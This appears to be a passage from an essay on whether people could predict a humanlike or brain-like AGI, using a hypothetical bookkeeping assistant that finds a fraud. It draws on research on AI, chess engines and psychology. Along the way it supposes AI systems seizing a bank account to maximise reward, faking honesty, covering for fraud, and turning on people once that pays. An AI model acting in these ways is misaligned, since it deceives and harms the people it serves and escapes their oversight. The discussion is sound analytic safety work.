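| Emulation of one bookkeeper's brain | Same as a person's | Same | Same until the scan |
| Brain-like AGI with copied social drives | Same | Similar, as far as the copying worked | Different |
| Brain-like AGI with an engineered reward | Same | Different | Different |
| Language model | Different | None, but it learned from the writing of people who had them | Different, but drawn from records of human lives |

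**The emulation.** Suppose the vendor has scanned an experienced bookkeeper and runs the copy as its assistant. The woman's choice is evidence about the copy's choice just as it would be about any employee's, and the probability q that the two belong to the same population is close to 1. She can get better evidence by asking the bookkeeper what he would do, or by asking people who have worked with him whether he ever stood up to a manager. If he would have taken a bribe, the copy may take one too, so the emulation is easy to predict but not necessarily honest. It begins to differ from him as soon as it starts work, because it has no wages to lose and no home to go to.

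The assistant with copied social drives feels something like guilt and wants somebody to think well of it. To predict what it will do about the invoices, the woman needs to know whose good opinion it wants. In his July 2026 notes on building AGI with humanlike social drives, Byrnes considers how people come to be proud of particular things. For example, a man might become a proud wine expert because the people he admires love wine. Byrnes thinks the designers of an AGI could influence whom it admires, but would have less control over what it does to win that person's approval. An assistant's designers might well make it care most about its user, who in this case is the director who invented the supplier. It could then be proud of keeping the director's secret, as a loyal secretary might be.

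The notes also raise a difficulty about what triggers the drives. Byrnes believes that innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and touch trigger people's social drives when another person is present. The drives extend to some other things too, but not all. Some people care what happens to flies, for example, but hardly anyone cares what happens to bacteria. An assistant that knows the company's shareholders only as entries in a register might be capable of compassion but never feel it for them. The woman would know how a compassionate person treats the victims of a fraud, but might not consider whether the assistant sees the shareholders as victims.

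Even so, she could use her imagination here to list likely responses, including loyalty, excuses, a quiet word with a colleague and a guilty confession. She could narrow the list by finding out whom the assistant looks up to.

**The AGI with an engineered reward.** Suppose instead that the vendor rewards its assistant each time a client signs off the month's accounts. The assistant learns as a person does, and it gets as much reward for satisfying the client with a forged explanation as with an honest one. Byrnes put a similar case to Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, in which a developer gives an AGI curiosity and rewards it whenever her bank balance rises. Cannell replied that this would obviously be disastrous, because once the AGI was more capable than people, its best course would usually involve taking control of the account. Byrnes agreed, but thought somebody might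 well try it.

Both men reached that prediction by asking what the AGI had reason to do, given its reward, rather than by imagining how it would feel. This kind of goal prediction also works for a paperclip maximiser. The woman could use it to predict what the assistant would do for the sign-off reward. She would have to allow for the possibility that the assistant had learned to want something slightly different from what the reward measured, as the robot with the secret button did. If she asked instead what she would do in its place, her answer would include her own horror of being caught forging documents. The shared algorithm might still help her predict smaller things, such as how fast the assistant picks up a new client's habits.

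The makers of language models haven't given them social drives, but the models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they learned by imitating people who have it. Byrnes accepts this. He reports that pessimists call the behaviour fake or brittle and expect it to break down as the models become more capable. He takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI.

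If Byrnes is right, the woman will guess the language model's motives better than those of the brain-like AGI with the engineered reward. The AGI shares her algorithm, but the language model has absorbed much of what people like her say and do when they find a fraud. Predictability is therefore a reason to favour brain-like AGI over language models only if the AGI shares human drives as well as the algorithm. Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to supply those drives by default. He points out that nobody yet knows how to write Approval Reward into source code, and that almost all the reward functions in the research literature respond only to outward behaviour.

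### The case for anthropomorphic reasoning

In their 2017 paper *Anthropomorphic Reasoning about Neuromorphic AGI Safety*, David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued that anthropomorphic reasoning about an AGI's behaviour is both appropriate and crucial if the AGI imitates the essential computations of human cognition, but not for other kinds of AGI. They also proposed that the basic drives behind social interaction may be essential for developing cognitive abilities, and that these drives offer a starting point for making the AGI friendly to people.

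That second proposal would strongly support premise 3. If a brain-like system needs social drives to become generally intelligent, then nobody can build a competent assistant that has the human algorithm and only a sign-off reward. Any brain-like AGI that worked would be humanlike in the sense the argument requires.

Byrnes thinks this is partly right. He suspects that an AGI needs curiosity and a built-in tendency to pay attention to people and their speech, since a system with curiosity alone might study only the colours of pebbles. But paying attention to people is different from caring what happens to them. As evidence, he points out that the strength of social drives varies greatly among autistic people, sociopaths and everyone else, and that all these groups include clever people who achieve difficult things. This shows that people can be intelligent with very different strengths of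 social drive, but it is weaker evidence about a mind with no social drives, because no known person lacks them entirely.

Jilk and his co-authors also discussed raising an AGI in a loving human family. They proposed installing human social drives first, unlike the people Byrnes criticises for this idea. Byrnes thinks such an upbringing would probably work, but doubts that it is necessary.

Herd has since written in an online comment that he no longer thinks the paper's approach is adequate for aligning an AGI, meaning giving it goals its makers would endorse, even if the AGI is fairly humanlike. One reason is that the AGI probably won't have human prosocial instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. The other is that people behave well only within a particular kind of society, and an AGI wouldn't live in one. Genocide and slavery are cited as evidence in the same discussion. On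 that account, a few instigators may be psychopaths, but most participants have ordinary instincts. They persuade themselves that the victims started it or aren't really human, or they go along with their neighbours because their families would suffer if they refused.

Herd's first reason is a strong objection to premise 3 as a forecast, since it implies that a humanlike AGI is unlikely to exist. It does not affect the claim that such an AGI would be predictable if somebody built one. His second reason concerns how such an AGI would behave, and an AGI can be predictable without behaving well. Anyone who knows some history can predict that ordinary people will do terrible things under certain pressures, and could predict the same of an AGI that was like them. The woman might foresee quite accurately that the assistant would decide the fraud's victims deserved it. But she would probably need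 to know the history to do so, because people who imagine themselves in a perpetrator's place tend to imagine that they would have refused.

### Inside and outside the human range

Byrnes describes two arguments a developer might give for trusting an AGI that has social drives. He calls the first easy and reliable. If the AGI is within the human range in every respect, then whatever is true of people in general is true of it, so developers can learn about it by looking at people. The second argument is hard because it requires an account of how innate drives combine with life experience to produce moral intuitions, detailed enough for developers to work out which drives and experience would give the result they want. Byrnes says nobody has written this account yet.

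He is almost certain that developers will need the hard argument. An AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Neuroscientists are also unlikely to work out all the social circuitry in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he suggests they can realistically hope to understand the 20 per cent of it that produces 80 per cent of human social behaviour. An AGI might also be larger than a brain, with ten times as many neurons, for example, which raises the separate question of how people could predict an agent more capable than themselves.

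Developers would also have good reasons to deliberately give an AGI drives outside the human range. Hardly anyone wants an AGI that feels rage, craves power or enjoys other people's misfortunes. Byrnes believes that the circuit behind spite can be separated from the one behind compassion, so a designer could remove spite and increase compassion, perhaps beyond the level found in any person. He expects side effects, and he allows that some good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

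In his notes of July 2026, Byrnes gives an example of how large a side effect could be. Someone whose only social drive was sympathy would want people to feel more pleasure and less pain. Byrnes thinks that a powerful AGI with only this motive might strap everybody to a table and attach a heroin drip. Ordinary people feel sympathy too but don't want to do that to their neighbours, in his view because Approval Reward leads them to respect other people's preferences and to care what sort of person they are. So a designer who strengthened sympathy to make an AGI kinder might upset the balance between the two drives and make it do something that no kind person would consider. The woman at the vendor would be misled if she predicted this AGI's behaviour from that of the kind people she knows.

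But "every respect" is a very strict condition. Byrnes needs it because he wants an argument people could rely on when a great deal is at stake, but a prediction can be useful without it. She can predict a colleague who lost his sense of smell as a child, or grew up on an oil rig, because those differences have no bearing on false invoices. An AGI with a strange body and childhood might be just as easy to predict on this one question. But it is hard to know which differences have no bearing. She can judge this for people from a lifetime of watching them, but for an AGI she would need the unwritten textbook.

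Byrnes still sees some value in a partial likeness. One reason he gives for following human templates is that designers can then draw on human experience when they try to think of ways the system could fail. This requires less likeness than prediction does, because a failure only has to be possible to be worth checking. For example, anyone who has worked in an office could suggest that an approval-seeking assistant might learn to seem honest instead of being honest. Byrnes worries about this failure, since an AGI would find it easier to learn how it comes across to the people who praise it.

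### An argument that human values are easy to come by

Cannell holds that the human range is much harder to leave than Byrnes supposes. He argued this in a comment thread on whether people are good reference points for future AI, where a commenter, Jon Garcia, had suggested that the first AGIs might have goals as alien as a superintelligent spider's. Cannell called the fear of anthropomorphising AI a ridiculous blind spot. He argued that an AGI is by definition an artificial system that thinks, and that humans are the only other things that clearly think. He added that people who expected AI to resemble the brain had correctly predicted the success of neural networks and the need for long training.

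Cannell's main argument is that any system that learns to act in a complicated environment needs a motive of its own that works everywhere, because the real world doesn't provide a score. Even in some Atari games, a simple score is barely enough to teach a system to play. His candidates for this motive are curiosity and empowerment, the drive to control what happens next. He thinks that a child who has learned what other people are like will naturally try to influence them, and that the desire for status is just this desire for influence. On his account, an AGI would get its more specific values as people do, by absorbing them from human culture, so they would mostly fall within the wide range of values people already hold.

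Byrnes replied that people seek revenge because they feel a burning desire for it, not because they have worked out that it benefits them, and that they sometimes ruin their lives to get it. He takes this as a sign of innate circuitry that evolved in small groups of hunter-gatherers, and that an AGI designed to invent solar cells wouldn't need. Cannell answered that revenge is only planning while angry, but agreed that anger is innate and that a designer could leave it out.

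He also agreed that altruism depends partly on innate circuitry. He thought designers would have to give an AGI something equivalent, and might find it difficult to make that work at scale. The two men therefore disagreed less than it first seemed. Both thought that an AGI with a brain's learning algorithm would be curious, that it would be interested in power unless its designers prevented this, and that it would care about people only if somebody succeeded in making it care.

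The woman at the vendor can predict, without imagining herself in an agent's place, that it will want information and influence even if nobody designs it to, since these are useful for nearly any goal. She would need her own feelings to predict other traits, such as reluctance to betray a colleague, and Cannell and Byrnes both expect that designers would have to build those in. If Cannell is right that an AGI would absorb the rest from human culture, her predictions might still hold, but culture would also teach it what people think of betrayal without making it care. Byrnes observes that intelligent sociopaths often understand honour very well and aren't moved by it.

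### People with different minds

People differ in their social responses, so how well they predict each other is indirect evidence of how similar two minds must be for one to predict the other. Autistic people often have trouble reading non-autistic people, and psychologists long treated this as a deficit in the autistic person. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that the difficulty is mutual, because each person is trying to understand someone who experiences the world differently. He called this the double empathy problem.

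Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues tested the neglected question of how well non-autistic people read autistic people in *How Easy Is It to Read the Minds of People with Autism Spectrum Disorder?* (2016). They filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four events, and asked non-autistic viewers which event each person had experienced. The viewers were right more often about the non-autistic people. Other viewers rated the autistic people as expressive as the non-autistic people for three of the four events, so the autistic people's reactions seem to have been no weaker, but different from what the viewers expected.

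Results from actual conversation are less clear. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had groups of eight people pass a story from one to the next. Groups of autistic people kept as many details as groups of non-autistic people, while mixed groups lost more. This seems to support Milton, but the study had only nine groups. In their larger study of 311 people, published in 2025, mixed groups passed on information as well as the others.

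These studies measure how well people read reactions and retell stories. None of them tested whether a non-autistic person could predict an autistic colleague's decision from the colleague's beliefs and desires. It also isn't clear that autistic and non-autistic people differ in their drives, rather than in how they perceive and express things. The film experiment does show that one person can't always read another's reactions, even though both are human. The larger conversation study suggests that talking can make up for some of the difference.

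Psychopathy is closer to Byrnes's worry about an AGI without Approval Reward. Psychopaths typically lack guilt and are callous and manipulative, and Byrnes thinks this is because their approval and sympathy drives are very weak. In *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (2009), Stephen Porter, Leanne ten Brinke and Kevin Wilson reviewed the files of 310 men in Canadian prisons. Those with high scores on the standard psychopathy checklist had committed more offences than the others, yet they were about two and a half times as likely to win early release. The study doesn't record why the authorities made these decisions. A plausible explanation is that the prisoners feigned remorse convincingly, and people who feel remorse themselves believed them.

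Ordinary people also find selfishness hard to spot. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson et al., 2013), students chatted in groups of three, then played a surprise prisoner's dilemma and guessed one another's choices. Their guesses were no better than chance. Most students who defect aren't psychopaths, so this shows how little a conversation reveals about anyone's choice in such a game.

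People can imagine a mind without guilt. Novelists do it well, and the woman at the vendor could think like an embezzler if someone told her she was dealing with one. The parole decisions suggest that the harder part is knowing when to imagine such a mind, because a person without guilt can behave for an hour like a person who has it. The checklist that picked out the prisoners with the worst records is theory-based prediction, because it adds up facts about a person's history and conduct. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent would be a description of the reward function its makers had written, and the woman would have to give that more weight than her impression of the assistant.

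## Predicting an agent more capable than oneself

Suppose the vendor has given its assistant human drives, and the assistant cares about the same things as the woman who has to predict it. It can still surprise her by thinking of something she didn't. She thought of rechecking the figures, talking to a colleague or going to the authorities. The assistant might ask every supplier to confirm its bank details by phone, which would expose the false one without accusing anybody. She wouldn't have predicted this plan, even though she would approve of it as soon as she heard it.

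### The same values and fewer ideas

A simple model shows how fast predictions get worse as the gap in ability grows. An agent considers n options, whose values are independent draws from one distribution, and takes the best. The predictor would rank the options exactly as the agent does, but she thinks of only m of them, picked at random, and predicts that the agent will take the best of those.

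Each of the n options is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on her list with probability m/n. If it is there, she will name it, because it beats everything else on the list. Otherwise, she will name something else and be wrong. Her chance of predicting the choice is therefore exactly m/n.

The table gives the results for a predictor who thinks of ten options, when values are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

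| Options the agent considers | Chance that she predicts its choice | Average value of the option she names | Average value of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 91 | 91 |
| 100 | 10% | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 91 | 99.9 |

Goldman required the predictor and the target to use the same process, or relevantly similar ones. Here the processes differ only in how they generate options, but that difference makes the prediction fail even though the values match perfectly.

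She can still predict that the agent's choice will be at least as good, by the values they share, as the best option she found, because the agent has considered everything she thought of. How much better depends on how the options' values are distributed. In the table, the improvement is at most about nine points. But if most options are mediocre and a few are excellent, so that their values follow an exponential distribution, the best of ten options is worth about 2.9 times the average option, and the best of a thousand about 7.5 times.

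The model makes prediction look harder than it usually is, because the options that occur to people aren't a random sample. If a child runs into the road, braking occurs to everyone. If the best option is obvious to both parties in a share s of cases, and the model describes the rest, her chance of being right is s + (1 − s)m/n. This is just over 50 per cent when s is one half, she considers m = 10 options and the agent considers n = 1,000. Good options also tend to resemble one another, so she might predict that the assistant will make some discreet check even if she can't guess which one.

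In other ways the model overestimates how well she can predict the agent. It assumes that she knows what each option is worth once she has thought of it, but a weak chess player can list every legal move and still not see which is best. It also assumes that the agent never overlooks an option she would find. If the agent has odd blind spots, as language models do, its choice could be worse than hers.

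In this model, two agents have the same values if they rank every outcome in the same order. Agents can share all their drives and still rank outcomes differently. Two colleagues who both want a promotion want different people to get it. The director who invented the supplier has the same drives as the woman at the vendor, and if he were cleverer, he would find a way of stealing that was better for him and worse by her standards. So if the assistant is humanlike but doesn't share her particular concerns, she can only expect it to do at least as well, by its own standards, as she would in its place.

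### Characters cleverer than their authors

Novelists face the same problem. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge advised other writers to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. *Vinge law*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account and gives Yudkowsky's version of the lesson: characters can't be much smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how the character would think. Someone who simulates a more capable agent is in the author's position, except that the agent's actual behavior can prove the simulation wrong.

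The entry also argues that anyone who plays chess worse than Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, must sometimes fail to predict its moves. If you could always predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it does by making the same moves. The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out predicting most of the moves. Someone could do that and still lose to Deep Blue, because a few bad moves are enough to lose a game.

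Speed is less of an obstacle than quality of thought. According to the entry, another novelist, Larry Niven, remarked that an author can spend months on a puzzle that a character solves in seconds. Likewise, if the assistant only thinks faster than the woman at the vendor, she and some colleagues could spend a week working out what it will decide in a minute. In the model, m grows as they work, but it can't reach n if some of the assistant's ideas would never occur to any of them.

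### Knowing the destination without the route

In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", if one can't tell their moves apart. In any position, he would predict the same move for both men, the one that looked best to him, but his belief leads him to predict that Kasparov will win the game.

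He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if they had set out from another part of town. To be confident of this, he has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

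This kind of goal prediction still works as an agent becomes more capable, provided the predictor knows what the agent wants. With a paperclip maximiser, she can predict only that there will be many paperclips. An agent that ranked outcomes just as she does would also avoid bad side effects she hadn't thought to mention. Yudkowsky's friend, for example, presumably won't knock down pedestrians on the way to the airport, although nobody told him not to.

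Simulation can help with the first thing Yudkowsky has to believe about his friend, which is that the friend wants him to catch the flight. He knows this partly because he would want the same if he were driving. If the woman at the vendor shares the assistant's drives, she can work out what it wants in the same way, and then expect it to succeed by means she can't foresee. A mistake about what it wants becomes more serious as its ability grows, because a weak agent with the wrong goal often fails to achieve it.

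### Bostrom's three routes

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that even a superintelligence, an agent that reasons far better than any human, might be partly predictable, and he gave three ways to predict one.

One way to predict a more capable agent is from the goal its designers choose for it. If they can make the agent stably pursue that goal, anyone who knows the goal can predict that the agent will pursue it. Some prediction may be possible before the agent exists, from knowing who will build it and what they will want it to do.

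Another way to predict a more capable agent is to consider what it inherited. An AI made directly from a human template, such as a detailed emulation of a person's brain, might keep some of that person's motives even after its makers enhanced it into a superintelligence. Bostrom cautions that the emulation's goals and values could easily become corrupted during the copying, or later as it runs and is enhanced.

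The remaining way to predict such an agent is to ask what would be useful for almost any goal. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. These predictions become more reliable as the agent becomes more capable, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. But what is useful depends on the agent's situation. An agent that can rely on expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. As an example of an animal that stops needing some of its intelligence, Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after it settles on a rock.

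The scanned bookkeeper fits the inheritance route exactly. But the vendor would have to enhance him to make him much more capable than the woman predicting him, and Bostrom's caution applies as soon as it does. A brain-like AGI with copied social drives fits less well, because its builders would write its drives themselves instead of copying a particular person. Predicting it from its human drives therefore relies on design competence as well as inheritance, since one has to trust both that the drives were the right ones and that the builders wrote them correctly.

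None of the three routes lets us predict an agent's choices. Bostrom says explicitly that instrumental reasons don't, since an agent might pursue useful things in ways that don't occur to us, possibly even by exploiting undiscovered physical phenomena.

### What chess shows about the gap

Chess is useful for studying differences in ability because both sides have the same kind of goal, and everyone knows what it is. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) compared engines with human players on the chess website Lichess. For each of nine skill levels, they took about 500,000 positions from real games and counted how often an engine would have chosen the player's move.

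The rate at which an engine matches a player's moves shows how well the engine predicts the player. It also measures how well the simplest kind of simulation would predict the engine, because a player who predicts that the engine will do whatever he would do is right exactly as often as the engine matches his move.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested two kinds of strong chess engine. Stockfish searches ahead through continuations and judges the resulting positions by rules that human experts developed. Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. They then built their own engine, Maia, by training a network like Leela's on 12 million human games at each level of skill to make the move a person at that level would make.

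The table gives agreement rates for the strongest version of each engine and for players rated about 1900, when the average rating on the site was 1525.

| Pair | Positions in which both chose the same move |
|---|---|
| Stockfish and the 1900-rated players | 41% |
| Leela and the 1900-rated players | 46% |
| Maia (1900 version) and the 1900-rated players | 53% |
| Maia (1900 version) and Leela | 63% |
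| Maia (1900 version) and Stockfish | 46% |
| Leela and Stockfish | 47% |

A player who projected onto Leela would thus be right nearly half the time, although Leela plays far better than he does. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg don't report how often he would be right about another player of his own strength, but it is unlikely to be much more than half the time, since Maia, trained on 12 million games at that level, is right only 53 per cent of the time. So in ordinary positions, a large gap in ability seems to reduce a predictor's accuracy much less than the m/n model suggests.

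One reason is that strong and weak players often see the same obvious move, such as taking back a piece. The engines matched people more often when the best move was much better than the second best. Another reason is that many positions have several good moves, so even equally strong players can choose different ones. The strongest version of Leela agreed with Stockfish in 47 per cent of positions, and an engine that imitates club players did so in 46 per cent.

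The kind of player matters as well as its strength. Commentators had said that AlphaZero played in a more human style than older engines, and Leela matched people's moves more often than Stockfish did, by five percentage points. Making Stockfish weaker didn't make it more like a person. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited it to a very shallow search, its agreement with the 1900-rated players fell to between 35 and 39 per cent. This gives premise 2 some support, because it suggests that a system of a more familiar kind is easier to predict at any level of ability. But five points is a small advantage, and Leela isn't brain-like, so the result is only weak evidence of how much easier a brain-like AGI would be to predict.

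But agreement on most moves doesn't mean agreement on the ones that matter. The weakest version of Maia chose the same move as the strongest Leela in 57 per cent of positions, yet in a later study a Maia engine scored 0.0 per cent in ordinary games against a small version of Leela. Similarly, the woman at the vendor might correctly predict what the assistant does on nearly all of its working days but be wrong about the invoices.

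*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) refers to the best-known surprise in Go, which came in 2016 in the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but AlphaGo went on to win. The commentators knew what the program was trying to do and were far better players than most people who will ever have to judge an AI, but they still misread the move after seeing it, and predicting it would have been harder.

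Machines have become better at predicting people. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces Maia's nine separate models with one, trained on 169 million games. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25 per cent improvement from a method meant to represent how players think as well as what they do. All these systems rely on large records of human games. A person can predict a more capable agent from its record only after it has made many choices.

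### Partners that weaker players can follow

Builders of a capable agent could also try to make it easier for weaker agents to follow. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) did this with a version of chess in which a strong engine and a weak one play as a team. Before each move, a coin toss decides which one plays, and they can't consult, so a brilliant plan is useless if the weak partner won't see how to continue it. The weak partner was the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, who are in roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess.

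Their best engine for this game looked ahead one move by each side and used models of the other players to predict their likely moves. Teamed with Maia, it won 66.5 per cent of the points against Leela teamed with an identical Maia. In ordinary chess it scored only 14 per cent against Leela. Another engine, which searched ahead using only Maia's judgement, won 60 per cent in a variant where the strong partner names the type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. Without partners, it scored less than 1 per cent against Leela.

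An agent can become a better partner by giving up some strength. In the coin-toss games, the best engine's own moves lowered its chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. Its weak partner's moves lowered it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the weak player on Leela's side. Strong human players do this too. Hikaru Nakamura, a grandmaster, has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often picks a worse move because it suits the partner better.

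The engine was easy to follow, but much of its advantage came from setting traps, which made the opposing weak player's next move about 1.4 points worse. An agent that models people well can use that knowledge to help or mislead them, depending on what it wants.

The advantage also depended on knowing the partner. Hamade and colleagues paired the engine with models of 23 real players, but had it use a generic Maia of about the right strength instead of a model of each person. Its median score fell to 53.3 per cent, though it still won clearly with 18 of the 23. When they replaced the weak partner with a weakened Stockfish of the same strength, engines trained with Maia lost. All the partners were engines, so nobody knows yet how well this works with people. If it works well, the woman at the vendor could ask for an assistant that prefers steps a human bookkeeper would understand, and accept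 that it will sometimes do less well.

### Teaching the predictor

The other way to narrow a gap is to teach the person. Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that weren't in human play but that people might be able to learn. Four grandmasters first solved puzzles based on these ideas without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles.

The four players chose AlphaZero's move in 0, 33, 25 and 38 per cent of the puzzles before the lessons, and in 42, 58, 42 and 44 per cent afterwards. The average rose from about a quarter to a little under half. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in the whole study. The percentages fit 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, which would make the last player's gain a single puzzle. The puzzles were designed to be unusually hard to predict, so these scores aren't comparable with the match rates from ordinary games.

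The 2025 peer-reviewed version presents the result as evidence that even at the highest human level, people can learn from a machine. The result is also evidence that a predictor's limits aren't fixed. In terms of the m/n model, the grandmasters learned to think of options that hadn't occurred to them, or learned how good those options were.

These were among the best players in the world, though, and the system they learned from had no human drives and had never seen a human game. If people can learn to follow such a system, being humanlike isn't necessary for narrowing the gap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the ones AlphaZero formed in training, which may help explain how people can learn from it. The rules of chess may lead any good learner to some of the same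 ideas. It is harder to say whether any good learner would also arrive at human ideas of fraud, loyalty and embarrassment, because an agent can understand these without caring about them as people do.

### Whether greater ability would change the goals

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent's values stay fixed as its ability grows. If greater ability also changed what the agent wanted, even predictions of its goals would get worse, and a humanlike AGI might become less humanlike as its developers made it more capable.

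Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. If either is right, an AGI could in principle keep human motives however capable it became. But both are claims about which agents are possible, so we can't use them to predict what would happen to the motives of a particular brain-like AGI if its builders gave it ten times as many neurons.

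Byrnes says that he doesn't know whether greater intelligence would systematically change an AGI's motives. Among people, he sees no obvious connection between intelligence and caring about others. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and, as far as he can tell, a good person all round. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, was also brilliant, but Byrnes thinks very badly of him. Clever people differ from others in many other ways too, so any pattern would be hard to interpret. Even if someone found a clear connection, or showed that there was none, Byrnes would hesitate to extend the finding far beyond the range of human intelligence. The woman at the vendor can therefore learn almost nothing from the people she has met about how greater intelligence would affect the motives of an assistant far cleverer than any of them.

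Bostrom, like Byrnes, thinks that an agent usually has reason to protect its present goals, but he adds that people sometimes change theirs on purpose. Someone who does not yet care much for children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. A humanlike AGI might also decide to change its goals, and greater ability would give it more ways to do so. To predict its later goals, one would have to predict which changes it would choose.

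An agent's conduct could also change while its goals stayed the same. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi and cooperates with people because cooperation serves that purpose. It would turn on them as soon as it expected destroying humanity to yield more decimals. In a milder human case, a bookkeeper who is honest only because she fears being caught may start stealing once she learns how to hide it. A humanlike assistant that is honest for the same reason could learn to hide theft simply by getting better at accounts.

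## Predicting choices in circumstances the predictor has never faced

Even if an assistant had the woman's drives and were no smarter than she is, she could still mispredict it because she has never been in its position. Learning more about the assistant would correct some of her pretend inputs, but some of what goes into a decision, such as fear, isn't information. She may know that someone is frightened and still be unable to reproduce anything like that fear in her own decision-making.

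Imagining oneself in an unfamiliar situation can go wrong in two ways. The pretend input may be weaker than the real one, or leave part of it out, so the predictor imagines making a decision she wouldn't make if she were really there. Or living in the situation may change a person, in which case even an hour there wouldn't tell her what she would be like after a year. The first problem is much easier to study, because psychologists can put a volunteer in an uncomfortable situation for an hour but rarely for a year.

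### Forecasts of obedience

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment on 40 men from the New Haven area who thought they were helping with research on memory. Each man read out word pairs to a "learner" in the next room, whom he had seen strapped into a chair, and was told to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer. The switches were labeled from 15 to 450 volts, and the man was to move up one switch after each mistake. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then went silent. If the man giving the shocks wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four set phrases, the last of which was that he had no other choice.

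Milgram described this set-up in detail to 14 Yale seniors majoring in psychology and asked how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. The most pessimistic student thought that three of the hundred would go all the way to 450 volts, and the average forecast was 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65 per cent) did so, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. The average forecast was about 64 percentage points too low, whereas someone who knew nothing about people and guessed that half would obey would have been 15 points too low.

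Psychiatrists did no better at predicting how many people would obey orders to give a learner electric shocks. Milgram, in *The Perils of Obedience*, recalls asking them about a version in which the learner demanded to be let out at 150 volts and screamed at 285. They expected 4 per cent of people to reach 300 volts and about one in a thousand to give the strongest shock. In the experiment, 25 of the 40 participants gave it.

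The forecasters were very similar to the subjects. When Milgram tried the experiment on Yale undergraduates, about 60 per cent of them obeyed to the end, so most of the students who made the forecasts would probably have done the same. A colleague told him that Yale undergraduates were unusually aggressive and that ordinary people would behave quite differently, but ordinary people behaved much the same way.

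Another of Milgram's experiments suggests that the forecasters gave too little weight to the experimenter's orders when they imagined the decision. The procedure was the same, except that the experimenter told people they could choose any level for each shock. Over 30 trials the average shock was less than 60 volts. Of 40 people, 38 never went beyond 150 volts, and one (2.5 per cent) went to 450, which isn't far from the students' forecast of 1.2 per cent. The students seem to have predicted fairly well what people do to a stranger when nobody is telling them to hurt him, even though they had read that an experimenter would be giving orders.

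Milgram thought people kept going partly because they were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude if they stopped. He remarked that such feelings look small beside the violence. Someone reading about the experiment at a desk will give those feelings very little weight against a man pounding on a wall, but the men in the laboratory had the experimenter standing over them.

The students may not have been simulating anyone. They may have applied a general belief that ordinary people don't torture strangers, in which case their theory failed. The question encouraged this because it was about a hundred people. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that people think more about social norms, and less about what anyone will feel, when they predict a group than when they predict one particular person. Blaming simulation for an error requires experiments in which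 the predictors clearly imagined themselves in the situation.

### Hot and cold states

George Loewenstein, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, coined the term "hot-cold empathy gap" for an error that people make even about themselves. Someone who is calm, fed and comfortable underestimates how much hunger, pain, fear or craving would change what she wants and does. Conversely, hungry people overestimate how tempting a piece of chocolate cake will be after a large meal. Van Boven and colleagues explain the gap by noting that emotions affect what people attend to and how they interpret it, and that people are hardly aware of these effects even while they are happening.

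Michael Sayette, Loewenstein and others (2008) tested whether smokers who aren't craving a cigarette can predict what they will choose when they are, in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*. According to the University of Pittsburgh's press release, *Trouble Quitting?*, some of the 98 smokers came to a first session after 12 hours without a cigarette, and then had to hold a lit one without smoking it. Others smoked right up to the start. Both groups named the smallest payment for which they would put off smoking for five minutes at a second session, when everyone would be craving. When they were allowed to change the amount at that session, nearly half of those who had made their prediction without a craving asked for more, compared with a quarter of those who had been craving both times.

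The errors were moderate, and putting a price on a five-minute delay is very different from making a decision about fraud. But these smokers were well placed to predict accurately. Each was predicting a mind identical to his own, at most a few weeks ahead, in a state he had been in many times. He lacked only the craving. Loewenstein asked how people who had never smoked could hope to appreciate the craving if smokers themselves couldn't when they weren't feeling it.

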